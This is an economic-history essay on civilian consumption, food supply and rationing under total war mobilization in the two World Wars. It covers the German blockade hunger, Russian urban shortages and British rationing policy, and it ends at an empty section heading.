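# Civilian Living Standards under Total War Mobilization in the Twentieth Century

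## How war takes resources from civilians

In the First and Second World Wars, governments moved a large part of their labour, materials and output into fighting, and civilians lived on what remained. In total mobilization, the extreme form of this, the state directs as much of the economy to war as it can. At the height of the Second World War, the Soviet Union and Germany each used resources worth about three quarters of national income for war, and Britain used more than half. Civilian losses did not closely follow these percentages. Household consumption in the United States kept rising during the war, while millions of people in the Soviet Union died of hunger.

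### Output and its uses

National income is the value of what an economy produces in a year, which is also what people earn by producing it. Gross measures, such as gross national product (GNP), count all new machines and buildings, while net measures subtract depreciation, the wear on the old ones. The military share is war spending as a percentage of national income, and it can depend heavily on which measure is used. A study by B. A. Carroll put Britain's share at 64 percent in 1942 and the American peak at only 42 percent. In *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988), the economic historian Mark Harrison pointed out that Carroll had divided British spending by net income but American spending by gross product, with indirect taxes included. In the wartime United States the two measures differed by more than a fifth of GNP. When both countries are measured on a net basis and some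 other errors are corrected, reported war spending peaks at 57 percent of national income in Britain and 54 percent in the United States.

Whatever a country uses, it must either produce or import. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for such figures, treats this as the fundamental identity of the whole system. For a country at war it takes this form:

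**output + net imports = civilian consumption + civilian investment + war**

Net imports are imports minus exports, and in wartime they include aid from allies and goods seized from occupied countries. Civilian investment covers new houses, machines, railways and stocks of goods.

In *How to pay for the war* (1940), the British economist John Maynard Keynes calculated how much Britain could leave for civilian consumption from three estimates: the most the country could produce, how far imports could safely exceed exports, and how much the war would use up. He put output for the year to March 1939 at £4,850 million, of which private consumption took £3,710 million, government £850 million and net new investment £290 million. Keynes thought a well-organised economy could produce 15 to 20 percent more, which turned out to be cautious. By Harrison's figures, British output grew by more than a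 quarter between 1939 and 1943, and this growth covered just over half of the domestic resources Britain needed for the war.

The resources left for civilian uses in wartime depend on total output as well as the military share. Suppose that an economy produces 100 before the war, with imports equal to exports, and spends 15 on its armed forces, leaving 85 for civilian uses. In wartime the military share rises to 55 percent. If output grows to 120, the armed forces take 66 and leave 54 for civilian uses, 36 percent less than before the war. If invasion or blockade cuts output to 70, the armed forces take 38.5 and leave 31.5, a fall of 63 percent.

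Households do not have to bear all of that. If the original 85 consisted of 70 for household consumption and 15 for investment, the government can cut investment to 4 by stopping most building and letting the railways wear out. It can also obtain foreign supplies worth 10 more than the country exports.

| | Before the war | War, output rises | War, output falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 70 |
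| War | 15 | 66 | 38.5 |
| Left for civilian uses | 85 | 54 | 31.5 |
| Household consumption if investment is only 4 | 70 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Household consumption with net imports of 10 as well | 70 | 60 | 37.5 |

At a military share of 55 percent, household consumption might fall by 14 percent if output grows, investment is low and imports are available, or by 61 percent if output shrinks and there are no imports. Cutting investment protects consumption only for a time, because output later falls if nobody replaces worn-out machines and houses.

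The United States entered the war with idle workers and factories, and its output grew by about half between 1939 and 1944. Almost all of its war production came from that growth and from lower civilian investment, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, so it took little from household consumption. The Soviet economy, by contrast, was already short of labour in the late 1930s, so even rearmament before the war came largely out of household consumption.

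### From national totals to households

Real consumption per head is the quantity of goods and services that households use, adjusted for prices and divided by the number of civilians. The price adjustment is disputed for war economies. Soldiers are left out of the division because their food, clothing and housing come out of the military budget. In the growing economy above, before any imports, household consumption falls from 70 to 50, or by 29 percent. If a tenth of the civilians have joined the forces, the rest share that 50 and lose about 21 percent each. Harrison made this point against the historian Richard Overy, who had inferred heavy losses of consumption in Germany from its high military share. Because the army was supporting more and more German men, a high military share did not necessarily mean such losses.

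Civilian hardship also depends on which goods disappear. Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer (1942), in *The National Product and Its Composition*, a chapter of a wartime American study, tied civilians' sacrifice to the volume of particular goods left after the armed forces' needs were met. A family that goes without bread is worse off than one that goes without a new car of the same value. National accounts also miss much of the extra work done at home when the shops are empty, because they leave out unpaid cooking, mending and childcare, although they include the vegetables a household grows for itself.

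### Two ways of counting the military share

Goods from abroad make the military share harder to measure. Under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies from 1941 to 1945, American tanks sent to the Red Army were counted in both American and Soviet war spending. Harrison dealt with this by calculating two shares for each country. National utilization counts all the resources a country used for war, wherever they came from. Domestic finance subtracts net imports, which leaves the part the country covered from its own output. For the United States, a net exporter, national utilization excludes the goods sent to allies and domestic finance includes them.

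| Percent of net national income | National utilization, peak | Domestic finance, peak | Net imports, 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 76 (1943) | 66 (1942) | 18 |
| Germany | 76 (1943) | 60 (1943) | 16 |
| Britain | 57 (1943) | 47 (1943–44) | 10 |
| United States | 47 (1943–44) | 54 (1944) | −6 |

Soviet war use and the part of it financed domestically peaked in different years because Lend-Lease grew. Between 1942 and 1943, war use stayed at about three quarters of national income, but the part financed domestically fell from 66 to 58 percent of national income. Britain used a larger share of its income for war than the United States did, but the United States gave up a larger share of its own output.

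Harrison recommends national utilization for studying a country's priorities and domestic finance for studying how heavily it drew on its own economy. Domestic finance is more useful for studying civilians, because subtracting it from 100 gives civilian consumption plus civilian investment as a percentage of national income, whether the goods were produced at home or imported. At the peaks of mobilization, this civilian share was 34 percent in the Soviet Union, 40 percent in Germany, 46 percent in the United States and 53 percent in Britain. The American share was smaller than the British, but the American economy had grown much more.

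The domestic finance measure attributes all net imports to the war effort, although some were food and materials for civilians, so it gives a lower bound on what the war took from home output. It also counts as German output what foreign prisoners of war and forced labourers produced in Germany, where some 7.5 million of them were working by 1944.

These percentages have been revised since 1988. Harrison's later overview in *The economics of World War II* gave peaks of 61 percent for the Soviet Union, 70 for Germany and 55 for Britain, without subtracting imports. Part of the drop comes from dividing Soviet and German spending by gross product, which is larger than net income. The overview also gave 76 percent for Japan in 1944. A difference of a few points between two countries probably means little, but Britain's peak is still below those of the Soviet Union and Germany in the revised figures.

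### Measuring food

In wartime statistics, "food consumption" can mean rations, intake or availability. A ration is what a person was entitled to buy. Intake is what people ate, which was sometimes less than the ration, when shops ran short, and sometimes well above it, when people also got food from canteens, gardens or the black market. Availability is what the country could distribute. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) calculates it today by subtracting exports, animal feed, seed, industrial uses and losses from the total supply, then dividing what reaches households by the population.

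Food availability is normally higher than intake because households waste some of what they buy. Household surveys come closer to intake, but they use different definitions and have different errors, and FAO's *Food Balance Sheets and The Food Consumption Survey* cautions against expecting survey results to agree with availability figures. Availability is also an average, so a city can starve in a country that has enough food per head.

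Historians usually state all three quantities in calories (strictly, kilocalories) per person per day. To judge such a figure, one needs to know how much energy a body uses. FAO's *Energy requirements of adults* calculates this by multiplying the energy a person uses while lying awake at complete rest by a factor for activity. The table applies those factors to a woman of 55 kilograms, aged 30 to 50, and a man of 70 kilograms in his early twenties.

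| Calories per day | Factor | Woman, 55 kg | Man, 70 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rest | 1.00 | 1,290 | 1,745 |
| Short-term survival, wholly inactive | 1.21 | 1,560 | 2,110 |
| Minimum for emergency relief | 1.40 | 1,805 | 2,445 |
| Light work | 1.53 | 1,975 | 2,670 |
| Heavy work | 2.25 | 2,900 | 3,925 |

The survival factor comes from an expert meeting in the 1980s. Later FAO experts thought it too low for relief programmes, because people in a crisis are still somewhat active, and proposed 1.40 instead. At the high end, few people can keep up a factor above 2.40 for long.

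The League of Nations' *Report on the Physiological Bases of Nutrition* (1936) gives similar numbers. It allowed 2,400 calories a day for an adult who did no manual work, plus up to 75 for each hour of light work, 75 to 150 for moderate work and 150 to 300 for hard work. Eight hours of hard labour raised the requirement to between 3,600 and 4,800 calories. A nursing mother needed 3,000 before any allowance for housework, and a child of five or six needed 1,440 plus an allowance for play. If everybody received 2,400 calories, an office worker would have enough and a small child more than enough, but a labourer doing hard work would be at least 1,200 short every day.

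Hungry people also adapt, and this can make a bad diet look sufficient. A lighter body uses less energy. By the equation FAO uses for men between 18 and 30, a man whose weight falls from 70 kilograms to 55 burns about 225 fewer calories a day at rest, and he burns fewer still by moving less. His weight may then hold steady on a diet that would not support a day's work.

### How far the squeeze could go

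An economy cannot give everything to the war, because workers have to eat and machines wear out. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, uses the term "civilian replacement minimum" for the civilian output that keeps the population and the capital stock from shrinking. The Soviet Union went below this minimum in 1942, when output had fallen by a third and Allied aid added only about 5 percent. Harrison thinks it plausible that the country could not have both met the minimum and replaced the army's losses. At the worst point, living standards were roughly 40 percent below their prewar level. The Soviet war effort held, but Harrison had earlier judged that the economy probably could not have carried the domestic burden of 1942 for more than a year.

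Britain stopped well short of that. Harrison estimated that it could sustain at most about one arms worker for each soldier, with two more workers producing food, clothing and other necessities for them both. Further recruitment would have left either soldiers without weapons or arms workers without necessities. In March 1941 Winston Churchill, the prime minister, capped the army at two million. In the United States in 1942, the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan of the War Production Board used estimates of GNP and the labour force to challenge the supply demands of the president and the armed services. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) examines this episode, which historians call the feasibility dispute.

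Physical need, government policy and foreign supply each helped limit wartime cuts to civilian consumption, though they did not protect all civilians equally. Only in the Soviet Union did the cuts reach the physical minimum, and even there consumption fell below it for a time. The British government decided to stop earlier, when it faced a labour shortage and was receiving American supplies.

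## The First World War: hunger in Central Europe and Russia, adequate food in Britain

In 1914 most European governments expected a short war that would disrupt trade without forcing them to replace it. British planners intended to blockade Germany by sea, fund allies on the continent and field an army of about 130,000 (Broadberry and Howlett 2014, *Lessons Learned?*). At home the government's motto was "business as usual", although imports supplied about 60 percent of the calories in the British diet.

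Germany looked much safer, since prewar estimates put imports at 10 to 20 percent of its food. *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer 2020) describes official memoranda of 1912 to 1914 which concluded that German farms could feed the country in a war. In December 1914 the Eltzbacher commission, a group of experts, found that Germany imported 20 percent of its calories and 42 percent of its fats, and thought that people could make up the difference by changing their diet. Officials had no plan for shortages in the shops because they were counting on a quick victory (Davis 2014, *Food and Nutrition (Germany)*). All these calculations assumed that farms would keep producing roughly as much as in peacetime.

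### Why German food ran short

The British and French navies cut Germany off from the oceans at the outbreak of war. At first they stopped food only if it was going to the armed forces. In March 1915, after Germany had begun sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, Britain and France extended the ban to all German trade. Goods still reached Germany through neutral countries. New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million in a year, while its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. Britain then pressed the neutrals to limit what they bought and resold, and the United States joined this effort after entering the war in 1917. By 1918 German imports had fallen to a fifth of their prewar volume.

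Kramer thinks historians give the blockade too much of the blame, because Germany had gone to war with its own suppliers. Russia had provided a large part of its imported animal feed, and the British Empire almost half of its oil-seeds. This matters for deciding who was responsible, but Germans had the same amount to eat either way. Before the war Germany imported about 755,000 of the 1.86 million tons of fats and oils it used each year. In 1917 only about 5,000 tons came through the blockade, or 77 grams per person for the year.

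German farms also produced less. Two thirds of their male workers joined the army, which also took many of their horses. During the war the area planted with wheat and potatoes shrank by nearly a third, and the area under rye by 23 percent. Fertilizer was short because Germany had bought its saltpetre from Chile and the explosives industry needed the same nitrogen. German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and by Kramer's figures industry could meet 70 percent of farmers' demand by the end of 1915. Kramer counts this as a success, although farmers were still 30 percent short. Davis puts more weight on the army's prior claim to nitrogen, horses and labour.

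The German government tried to keep food affordable by capping prices, starting with potatoes in the autumn of 1914. Many farmers who thought the legal price too low fed their potatoes to their pigs, ate them or sold them privately. In response, the authorities forbade farmers to feed grain to animals in January 1915, and two months later ordered them to slaughter livestock in unusually large numbers. Württemberg, in the south-west, required food produced there to stay within its borders.

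By the end of the war, the black market handled between a third and a half of all meat, eggs and fruit, and a quarter to a third of milk, butter and cheese, according to contemporary estimates cited in Howard's *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany*. Prices there reached ten times the prewar level. A wartime account in The Independent describes a baker who got flour from the food authorities at $9 a bag and sold some of it for $55; it then passed through two dealers before a household bought it for $80.

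Food also ran short in Austria-Hungary, where large cities had shortages by October 1914 and rationing began in April 1915. The empire's total output fell by 27 percent during the war, compared with 18 percent in Germany, according to figures from Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison cited in *That is why Mark Harrison is "right and wrong"* (Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov 2018).

### Rations and diets in Germany

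German towns had bread coupons from January 1915, and by the winter of 1916–17 the authorities were rationing almost every food. The table shows the main steps in rationing, taken from Davis and Kramer, alongside Howard's figures for average meat consumption.

| | Civilian rations | Meat, soldiers (grams a day) | Meat, farm households | Meat, other civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | none; first price limits | 285 | 60 | 145 |
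| 1915 | bread from January | 132 | 60 | 135 |
| 1916 | nearly all foods by winter | 160 | 75 | 65 |
| 1917 | fats: 100 grams a week | 145 | 80 | 48 |
| 1918 | fats: 70 grams a week | 127 | 90 | 28 |

Before the war, farm families ate less than half as much meat as other civilians. By 1918 they ate three times as much as other civilians and 50 percent more than they had in 1914.

The worst period was the winter of 1916–17, which Germans remember as the "turnip winter". Potatoes ran out in the cities, and people ate swedes, which farmers had grown mainly as animal feed. Kramer, following a German study, blames farmers in the surplus regions for hoarding potatoes or feeding them to livestock while the towns went hungry. Supplies recovered somewhat after the harvest of 1917, although the diet had even less fat and protein than before.

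German History in Documents and Images' *Weekly Rations (October 1918)* lists a civilian's weekly ration as about 2.5 kilograms of bread, 2 to 2.5 kilograms of potatoes, 500 grams of marmalade, 250 grams of flour, 125 grams of beans or peas, half a litre of milk, 82 grams of butter and other fats, and 50 grams of meat. It also lists one gram of sugar, which must be a mistake, since Howard puts the sugar ration at 82 percent of prewar consumption. Without the sugar, the ration comes to roughly 1,600 calories a day at typical calorie values, about what a wholly inactive woman needs to survive in the short term.

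People who had only their rations were therefore in danger, and Davis reports evidence that some inmates of institutions starved. Most others found extra food. The meat ration in October 1918 was 7 grams a day, while civilians off the farms averaged 28 grams over that year, so much of their meat probably came from outside the rationing system. According to *The British Blockade During World War I*, a student essay, the physiologist Ernest Starling said that the average German ate fewer than 1,500 calories a day in 1917 and 1918. Since most people ate more than their rations, that figure is believable as a ration but much too low as an average intake over two years. Even so, a medical officer in Wiesbaden wrote in April 1917 that it was not rare for healthy adults to have lost sixty pounds since the war began.

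### Children's growth and civilian deaths

Children's heights and weights are better evidence of hunger than ration cards, because a child who eats too little gains less weight and later grows more slowly, wherever the food comes from. In *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, Cox (2013) analysed about 590,000 measurements that school doctors and teachers took between 1914 and 1924, with 1915 missing. The surviving records give averages for groups of pupils, and Cox used school type to distinguish working-class, middle-class and upper-class children. After adjustment for age, sex, region and class, boys in 1918 were 1.8 centimetres shorter than boys of the same age in 1914. Weight was lowest in 1919, when children were 0.57 kilograms lighter than in 1914.

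Working-class children, who were already about 5 centimetres shorter on average than upper-class children, lost the most. In 1918 they were still losing weight for their age, while middle-class and upper-class children had begun to regain a little. Cox suspects that richer parents were buying food on the black market. After the war the poorest children recovered fastest, probably because foreign relief went mainly to them, and by 1923 they were taller than working-class children had been in 1914.

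Cox attributes the damage to the blockade. The measurements show that children were badly underfed, but they cannot separate the effects of lost imports from those of lost farm workers or failed price controls.

Estimates of the deaths vary much more. In December 1918 the German health office announced that the blockade had killed 763,000 civilians. Critics said that it had inflated the number to resist Allied demands for reparations, but *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919* (Cundy, 2015) notes that the British official history also gave more than 750,000. In 1928 Franz Bumm, who had headed the health office during the war, put the total at 424,000. Howard counts 474,000 excess deaths from 1914 to 1919 within Germany's postwar borders, 271,000 of them in 1918. Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000.

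Much of the disagreement is about influenza. Estimates of German influenza deaths in 1918 range from 150,000 to 209,000, but Howard prefers Bumm's figure of only about 10,000. That figure is hard to accept because civilian deaths peaked at 191,000 in October 1918, compared with a monthly average of 79,000 in 1913, and the deadliest wave of the pandemic struck in the same weeks. Deaths among women aged 15 to 25 nearly tripled in 1918, and this influenza was unusually dangerous to young adults in well-fed countries too. Subtracting the higher influenza estimates from Howard's total would leave between 265,000 and 324,000 deaths.

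Howard's method also misses some deaths because it compares each year's total with that of 1913. Births fell from 1.84 million in 1913 to 0.93 million in 1918. Since about 15 percent of infants had been dying in their first year, this fall alone should have lowered deaths in 1918 by well over 100,000. Hunger and other causes had to add that many deaths before the method showed any excess. Millions of men had also left the civilian population for the army.

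Conscription does not distort the figures for deaths among women. Davis gives about 468,000 for 1916 and 523,000 for 1917, an increase of 55,000 before influenza arrived. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of hunger and disease, even for 1918. American investigators reported in January 1919 that hungry people usually died of infections their weakened bodies could not resist. The evidence supports a toll in the hundreds of thousands, but no single figure.

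### Why Russian cities lacked bread

Russia had been a major food exporter before the war, and once the Central Powers blockaded it, much of the grain it used to export stayed in the country. Yet by 1916 its cities were seriously short of food.

Food ran short in the towns largely because they had too little to offer the villages in return. Factories had turned to making weapons, so there was less cloth and fewer boots and tools for peasants to buy, and the prices of these goods rose. If the price of grain doubles while the price of cloth triples, a peasant gets a third less cloth for each sack of grain, even though he is paid twice as much money. He then has good reason to sell less grain and to eat the rest, store it or feed it to his animals. Broadberry and Harrison, in a passage that Kramer quotes, call the result "urban society's loss of entitlement", meaning that food still exists but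 townspeople can no longer buy it at the going price. The same thing happened in Germany, which also suffered a larger loss of imports.

Kramer himself lists different causes: the breakdown of transport, the loss of farm workers and horses to the army, and the failure of rationing. These explanations are compatible, because peasants with little to gain from selling grain have little reason to haul it to a distant railway station. The figures in Kazenkov and colleagues also suggest that industry had little left for the villages. By the time Russia stopped fighting, its output had fallen by almost a third, and the state was taking about half of what remained.

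In Petrograd, the capital, anger over bread helped start the revolution that overthrew the tsar in March 1917. Rationing had come late and only in some places. The provisional government that followed issued bread cards, but shortages continued because the cards only divided up the bread that reached the city and gave peasants no reason to send more grain.

### British households in 1918

Britain imported far more of its food than Germany did, yet fed its people much better. Its food supply was about 3,400 calories per person a day before the war and still about 3,300 in 1917 and 1918, according to Gazeley and Newell (2010), in *The First World War and Working-Class Food Consumption in Britain*. German submarines seriously threatened these imports. Germany returned to unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 and sank about 630,000 tons of shipping a month until the end of May. Losses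 then fell, largely because merchant ships began sailing in convoys under naval escort.

British food policy started slowly. Prices rose by 61 percent in the first two years of the war, and the government did not appoint a Food Controller until December 1916. From mid-1917 it concentrated on bread. Millers had to extract more flour from each ton of wheat and mix in other grains, and a subsidy cut the price of a four-pound loaf from 12 pence to 9. Bread was never rationed. Local rationing of sugar, butter and margarine began in December 1917, but a national scheme did not follow until July 1918.

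Price limits worked much better in Britain than in Germany, probably because the British government directly controlled most of the food. Much of it came through the ports, and by the end of the war the Ministry of Food was responsible for 85 percent of the supply. Germany had to collect food from a great many farms whose owners could hide it. Britain also guaranteed its own grain farmers a minimum price from 1917, which gave them a reason to grow more.

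The evidence that British workers were as well fed in 1918 as in 1914 comes almost entirely from a government inquiry, the Sumner Committee. In June 1918 it sent out about 10,000 forms through trade unions, co-operative societies and medical officers, asking working-class families what they had bought in a week, and received about 1,400 back. The committee had no survey from 1914, so it adjusted the results of one from 1904. It concluded that the working class as a whole could still buy food of about the same nutritional value, and that unskilled workers' families were slightly better fed than before.

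The comparison was flawed because the 1904 survey included too few poorly paid families and its published results did not separate skilled from unskilled workers. The committee therefore had to compare unskilled families in 1918 with an average that was too high for them. Gazeley and Newell went back to 990 of the original 1904 forms, sorted the families by the occupation and wage of the head of the household, and compared each group with similar families in 1918.

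| Per person per day | Calories, 1904 | Calories, 1918 | Change in calories | Change in vitamin C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers' families | 2,511 | 2,285 | −9.0% | −28% |
| Unskilled workers' families | 2,107 | 2,094 | −0.6% | −16% |

Skilled workers' families lost most, and the gap between the two groups shrank from about 400 calories to 190. Families everywhere ate more bread and bacon, but about half as much sugar and less than half as much butter, which they replaced with margarine. Purchases of vegetables other than potatoes fell by about 70 percent and of fruit by 80 percent. The government did not control the prices of most fresh vegetables and several kinds of fruit, and these prices rose steeply.

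Those last two figures are less certain than the others. The committee recorded only what families spent on fruit and vegetables, so Gazeley and Newell had to estimate the quantities from assumed prices. The survey also took place in early June, when gardens produced little. The fall was probably real, but its exact size and that of the vitamin losses that depend on it are doubtful.

To find out how much rationing had mattered, Gazeley and Newell used the 1904 forms to predict what families would have bought in 1918 at that year's prices and incomes. For sugar, the prediction was well above the ration, so rationing clearly limited how much people bought. For meat, lard and jam, families would not have wanted more than the ration allowed. Gazeley and Newell conclude that price controls changed the British diet more than rationing did.

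British household consumption fell moderately during the war. Broadberry and Howlett find that government spending rose from 8.1 percent of national output in 1913 to 38.7 percent in 1917, while household consumption fell from 77.2 to 60.2 percent. Output grew by about an eighth in those years, so total household consumption fell by roughly 12 percent. Consumption per civilian fell by less, because a fifth of all workers were by then in the armed forces.

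### Lessons drawn by 1939

Many German leaders came to believe that Germany had lost the war because of hunger at home and must never again depend on food its enemies could withhold. Some experts were already recommending self-sufficiency in 1918, and the Nazi government later made it a goal.

Historians disagree about whether hunger decided the war. Cronier (2021), in *Food and Nutrition*, says it contributed to the defeat of the Central Powers. Kramer argues that the army lost on the battlefield and that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to stop fighting. The timing supports Kramer's view, because Germans had more to eat in 1918 than in the turnip winter, when the country fought on. Albrecht Philipp, a conservative member of the Reichstag, made the same point to a parliamentary inquiry in 1927. The belief that hunger had decided the war survived, and Herbert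 Backe, a leading official in Nazi food policy, later invoked 1918 when he planned to starve the people of occupied Soviet territory.

British officials thought that the government had taken control of food and industry too late and one emergency at a time, so in the 1930s they drafted plans to take control as soon as another war began. The move from livestock to crops, for example, had little effect on harvests until 1918 but began almost immediately in the next war. When Britain declared war in September 1939, 50 million ration books were ready.

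## Britain, 1939–1945: less of most goods, enough food

By 1943 British households were buying about a sixth less than before the war, a somewhat larger fall than in the First World War. New cars and furniture almost disappeared from the shops, but the calories in the food supply fell by only about 6 percent.

### What households stopped buying

Household spending at prewar prices was 14 percent below its 1938 level in 1941 and 16 percent below it in 1943, when mobilization peaked. These estimates come from *The Cost of Increasing Effort*, a chapter of the official history *British War Economy* by W. K. Hancock and M. M. Gowing. People had the money to buy more. FitzGerald, Kenny and Lopez Cermeno (2021), in *Household Behaviour in Ireland, Sweden, the US and the UK under Rationing*, put households' real income after tax in 1943 at 3 percent above its 1938 level. But households saved almost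 24 percent of it, compared with 6 percent before the war, partly because they worried about the future and partly because there was so little to buy. Those numbers imply the same 16 percent fall in consumption.

The main source for the fall in purchases per head is a 1945 report for the Combined Production and Resources Board, through which Britain, the United States and Canada coordinated war production. Copeland, Jacobson and Clyman, who all worked on the report, quote its main findings in *Problems of International Comparisons of Income and Product* (1947). British purchases per head fell by 15 to 20 percent between 1938 and 1941 and stayed slightly below the 1941 level for the next three years, while purchases in the United States and Canada rose.

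The size of this fall depends on how one counts soldiers. The Central Statistical Office's *Statistical Digest of the War* (1951) gives Britain's population as 47.8 million in 1939 and 48.8 million in 1943, when 43.8 million were civilians. Dividing total spending by the whole population gives a fall of about 18 percent by 1943. Dividing it by civilians alone gives about 8 percent, which is too low because the total includes soldiers' spending. According to the Board's report, the average serviceman probably spent considerably more than the average civilian on beer, amusements and rail travel. If soldiers spent half as much as civilians overall, civilian consumption per head fell by about 13 percent.

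The table shows how spending on particular goods changed from 1938. The 1941 figures are Hancock and Gowing's, and the 1943 figures come from *Statistics food, clothing and houses*, a wartime summary of official statistics in the IBCC Digital Archive.

| Percent change from 1938 | 1941 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | nearly −20 | |
| Fuel and light | | −7 |
| Boots and shoes | | −25 |
| Clothing | −38 | −50 |
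| Household goods | −43 | |
| Hardware, pots and pans | | −67 |
| Furniture, furnishings and radios | | −75 |
| Private motoring | −76 | |
| Cars and bicycles | | −90 |
| Beer, tobacco and entertainment | higher | |

Food spending fell much more than calories did because people replaced meat, fruit and eggs with bread and potatoes, which were cheaper. Families also no longer paid to feed men who had joined the forces.

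At first, the fall in purchases of durable goods exaggerated the hardship. A family that bought no furniture in 1941 still had its old chairs, but clothes and sheets wore out faster. By 1943 and 1944, according to the Board's report, many of the clothes and linens in British homes would have counted as worn out even by the wartime standards of the United States and Canada. Poor planning also caused some shortages. Hancock and Gowing criticise the government for restricting civilian industries too evenly until the end of 1941, cutting the output of saucepans, prams and cups along with that of luxuries. By 1942 these necessities were dangerously scarce, and their makers found it very hard to expand again. In surveys described in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, about 40 percent of the housewives who tried to buy cups failed. Housewives also kept trying to buy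 bed linen, which was even harder to find.

### What else paid for the war

Lower consumption covered only part of the war's cost. By Harrison's figures, growth in output supplied just over half of the domestic resources the war needed. In 1941 Britain also ran down its buildings, machines and stocks at home by more than £350 million, and raised nearly £820 million by selling foreign assets or borrowing abroad. Hancock and Gowing reckoned that these sums together paid for about a third of that year's war costs.

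The government deliberately cut investment. From October 1940 anyone putting up a civilian building costing more than £500 needed a licence, and in April 1941 the limit fell to £100. The cuts saved labour and timber for the war but left Britain with worn-out machinery and too few houses.

Britain was still spending more than it earned in 1944, according to figures in Copeland and colleagues. National income was £8,412 million, while consumption came to £4,752 million and war spending to £4,493 million, leaving a shortfall of £833 million. Britain covered £655 million of this from abroad and £178 million by letting its domestic capital shrink. The true loss of wealth was larger, perhaps by 30 percent, because these accounts leave out bomb damage and merchant ships sunk. The Board's report concluded that, of the three countries, only Britain ended the war with less national wealth, once the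 peacetime value of war factories, trucks and ships was included.

These figures also exclude the weapons that the United States supplied under Lend-Lease. From 1941 the programme paid for American food as well, which Britain could no longer easily afford because it was short of dollars. Ships still had to carry that food across the Atlantic.

### Feeding more people from each shipload

Before the war Britain imported half of its meat, four fifths of its sugar, nine tenths of its cereals and flour, and nearly all of its fats, according to the Ministry of Food's *The Urban Working-Class Household Diet 1940 to 1949* (1951). The British Geriatrics Society's *As We Once Were* puts food imports at about 20 million tons a year. In the spring of 1940 Germany occupied Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium and defeated France, so Britain lost nearby suppliers. German submarines were also sinking its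 ships, and food had to share the remaining space with steel, timber and munitions.

In the summer of 1940 a committee of scientists worked out how little shipping the country could manage with. They calculated that wholemeal bread, oatmeal, fats, milk, potatoes and vegetables could meet all the population's nutritional needs, and that only the wheat and fats would have to come from overseas. Their reasoning was largely about calories per ton. A ton of flour has at least seven times as many calories as a ton of fresh oranges, and a ton of grain feeds far more people as bread than as pork, because pigs use up most of the energy in their feed.

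Ministers moved towards this diet but did not adopt all of it. The country did not have enough mills to make the oatmeal, and Churchill disliked any move towards such basic food. In November 1940, when the shipping shortage had become undeniable, the government cut fresh and canned fruit from the import programme. Imports of animal feed almost stopped by the end of the year. The weekly meat ration, set by price, fell from 2 shillings 2 pence in the autumn to 1 shilling by the end of March 1941, mainly because there were too few refrigerated ships. Ministers still planned to import 112,000 tons of tobacco in 1942 because they considered it important for morale.

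The government launched a campaign to plough up another 2.5 million acres and set prices to favour the crops it wanted most. It rationed animal feed from February 1941 and banned the feeding of wheat to livestock in March. Farmers kept far fewer pigs and hens, which lived largely on grain, but the government protected dairy cows because it wanted more milk. The scientists had also urged deeper cuts in beef cattle and sheep. Officials debated a mass slaughter for months, until the Ministry of Agriculture decided that a general feed shortage was unlikely in the coming winter. Hancock and Gowing think it was fortunate that the slaughter did not go ahead, since the original estimates were poor and the country would not have had enough cold storage for the meat.

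Millers could also get more flour out of the same wheat. White flour used a little over 70 percent of the grain, and the rest mostly went to animals. In early 1941 some officials proposed raising this share to 85 percent, which could have made eight weeks' supply of wheat last nine. Opponents argued that people disliked the darker loaf, that more of it would go stale, and that farmers would lose feed. The government feared the effect on morale when other foods were scarcest, so it chose to import more flour and raised the share by only a few points. It raised the share to 85 percent in 1942.

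Harrison and Voth argue that Britain and Germany both coped with economic warfare by shifting the burden to civilians. They think the British economy was hard to break and that German leaders lacked the patience or focus to do it.

### Rations, points and coupons

Britain rationed butter, bacon and sugar from January 1940, meat from March, and tea and margarine from July. Jam and cheese followed in 1941. Each person registered with a shop, and the Ministry of Food supplied the shop according to how many customers it had registered. Hammond (1951), in *Food*, the official history of food policy, emphasises that rationing therefore guaranteed people a share of these foods as well as limiting how much they could buy.

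Most adults received the same ration whatever their job, although a miner might need well over a thousand calories a day more than a clerk. This was workable because bread and potatoes were unlimited. A pound of bread has roughly 1,100 calories, so a man doing heavy work could make up most of the difference by eating an extra pound a day, if he could afford it. Hammond traces this approach to the First World War, when Royal Society scientists insisted on enough bread to meet everybody's energy needs.

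Workers could get extra food at canteens without giving up any of their rations. By the end of 1940 the government required every factory that did government work and had more than 250 workers to provide a canteen, and canteens received more food where the work was heavier. Miners and farm workers, who often had no canteen, got extra cheese. Local authorities opened "British Restaurants" that sold cheap meals to everyone.

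These fixed rations suited foods that nearly everybody ate every week, but not tinned salmon or dried beans, because there was too little of each to give everyone a useful amount. In January 1941 the ministry fixed the prices of about twenty groceries without controlling their supply, and they soon became hard to find, as potatoes had in Germany in 1914. Economists in the War Cabinet Offices proposed a points system. Everybody would receive the same number of points, which they could spend at any shop on any food in a large group. Each food would have a price in points as well as in money. If salmon sold out while beans piled up, the ministry could raise the points price of salmon and lower that of beans. Rich people could not buy up the salmon, because they would have no more points than anyone else.

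Officials had rejected points rationing in 1918, and most of the ministry's advisers opposed it again in 1941. They doubted that the ministry could adjust the points quickly enough or keep track of so many coupons. A cabinet committee overruled the ministry, and the scheme began in December 1941 with tinned meat, fish and beans and was immediately popular.

Clothes rationing had started on the same principle six months earlier, when supplies of cotton and wool for civilians were down to about 20 percent of normal. Under the planned ration, poorer people could still buy as many clothes as they usually did, or even more. Ministers expected that without rationing, richer customers would empty the shops at the first sign of a shortage. Making enough clothes to avoid rationing would have required another 200,000 tons of raw materials and 350,000 more workers.

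### Keeping food affordable

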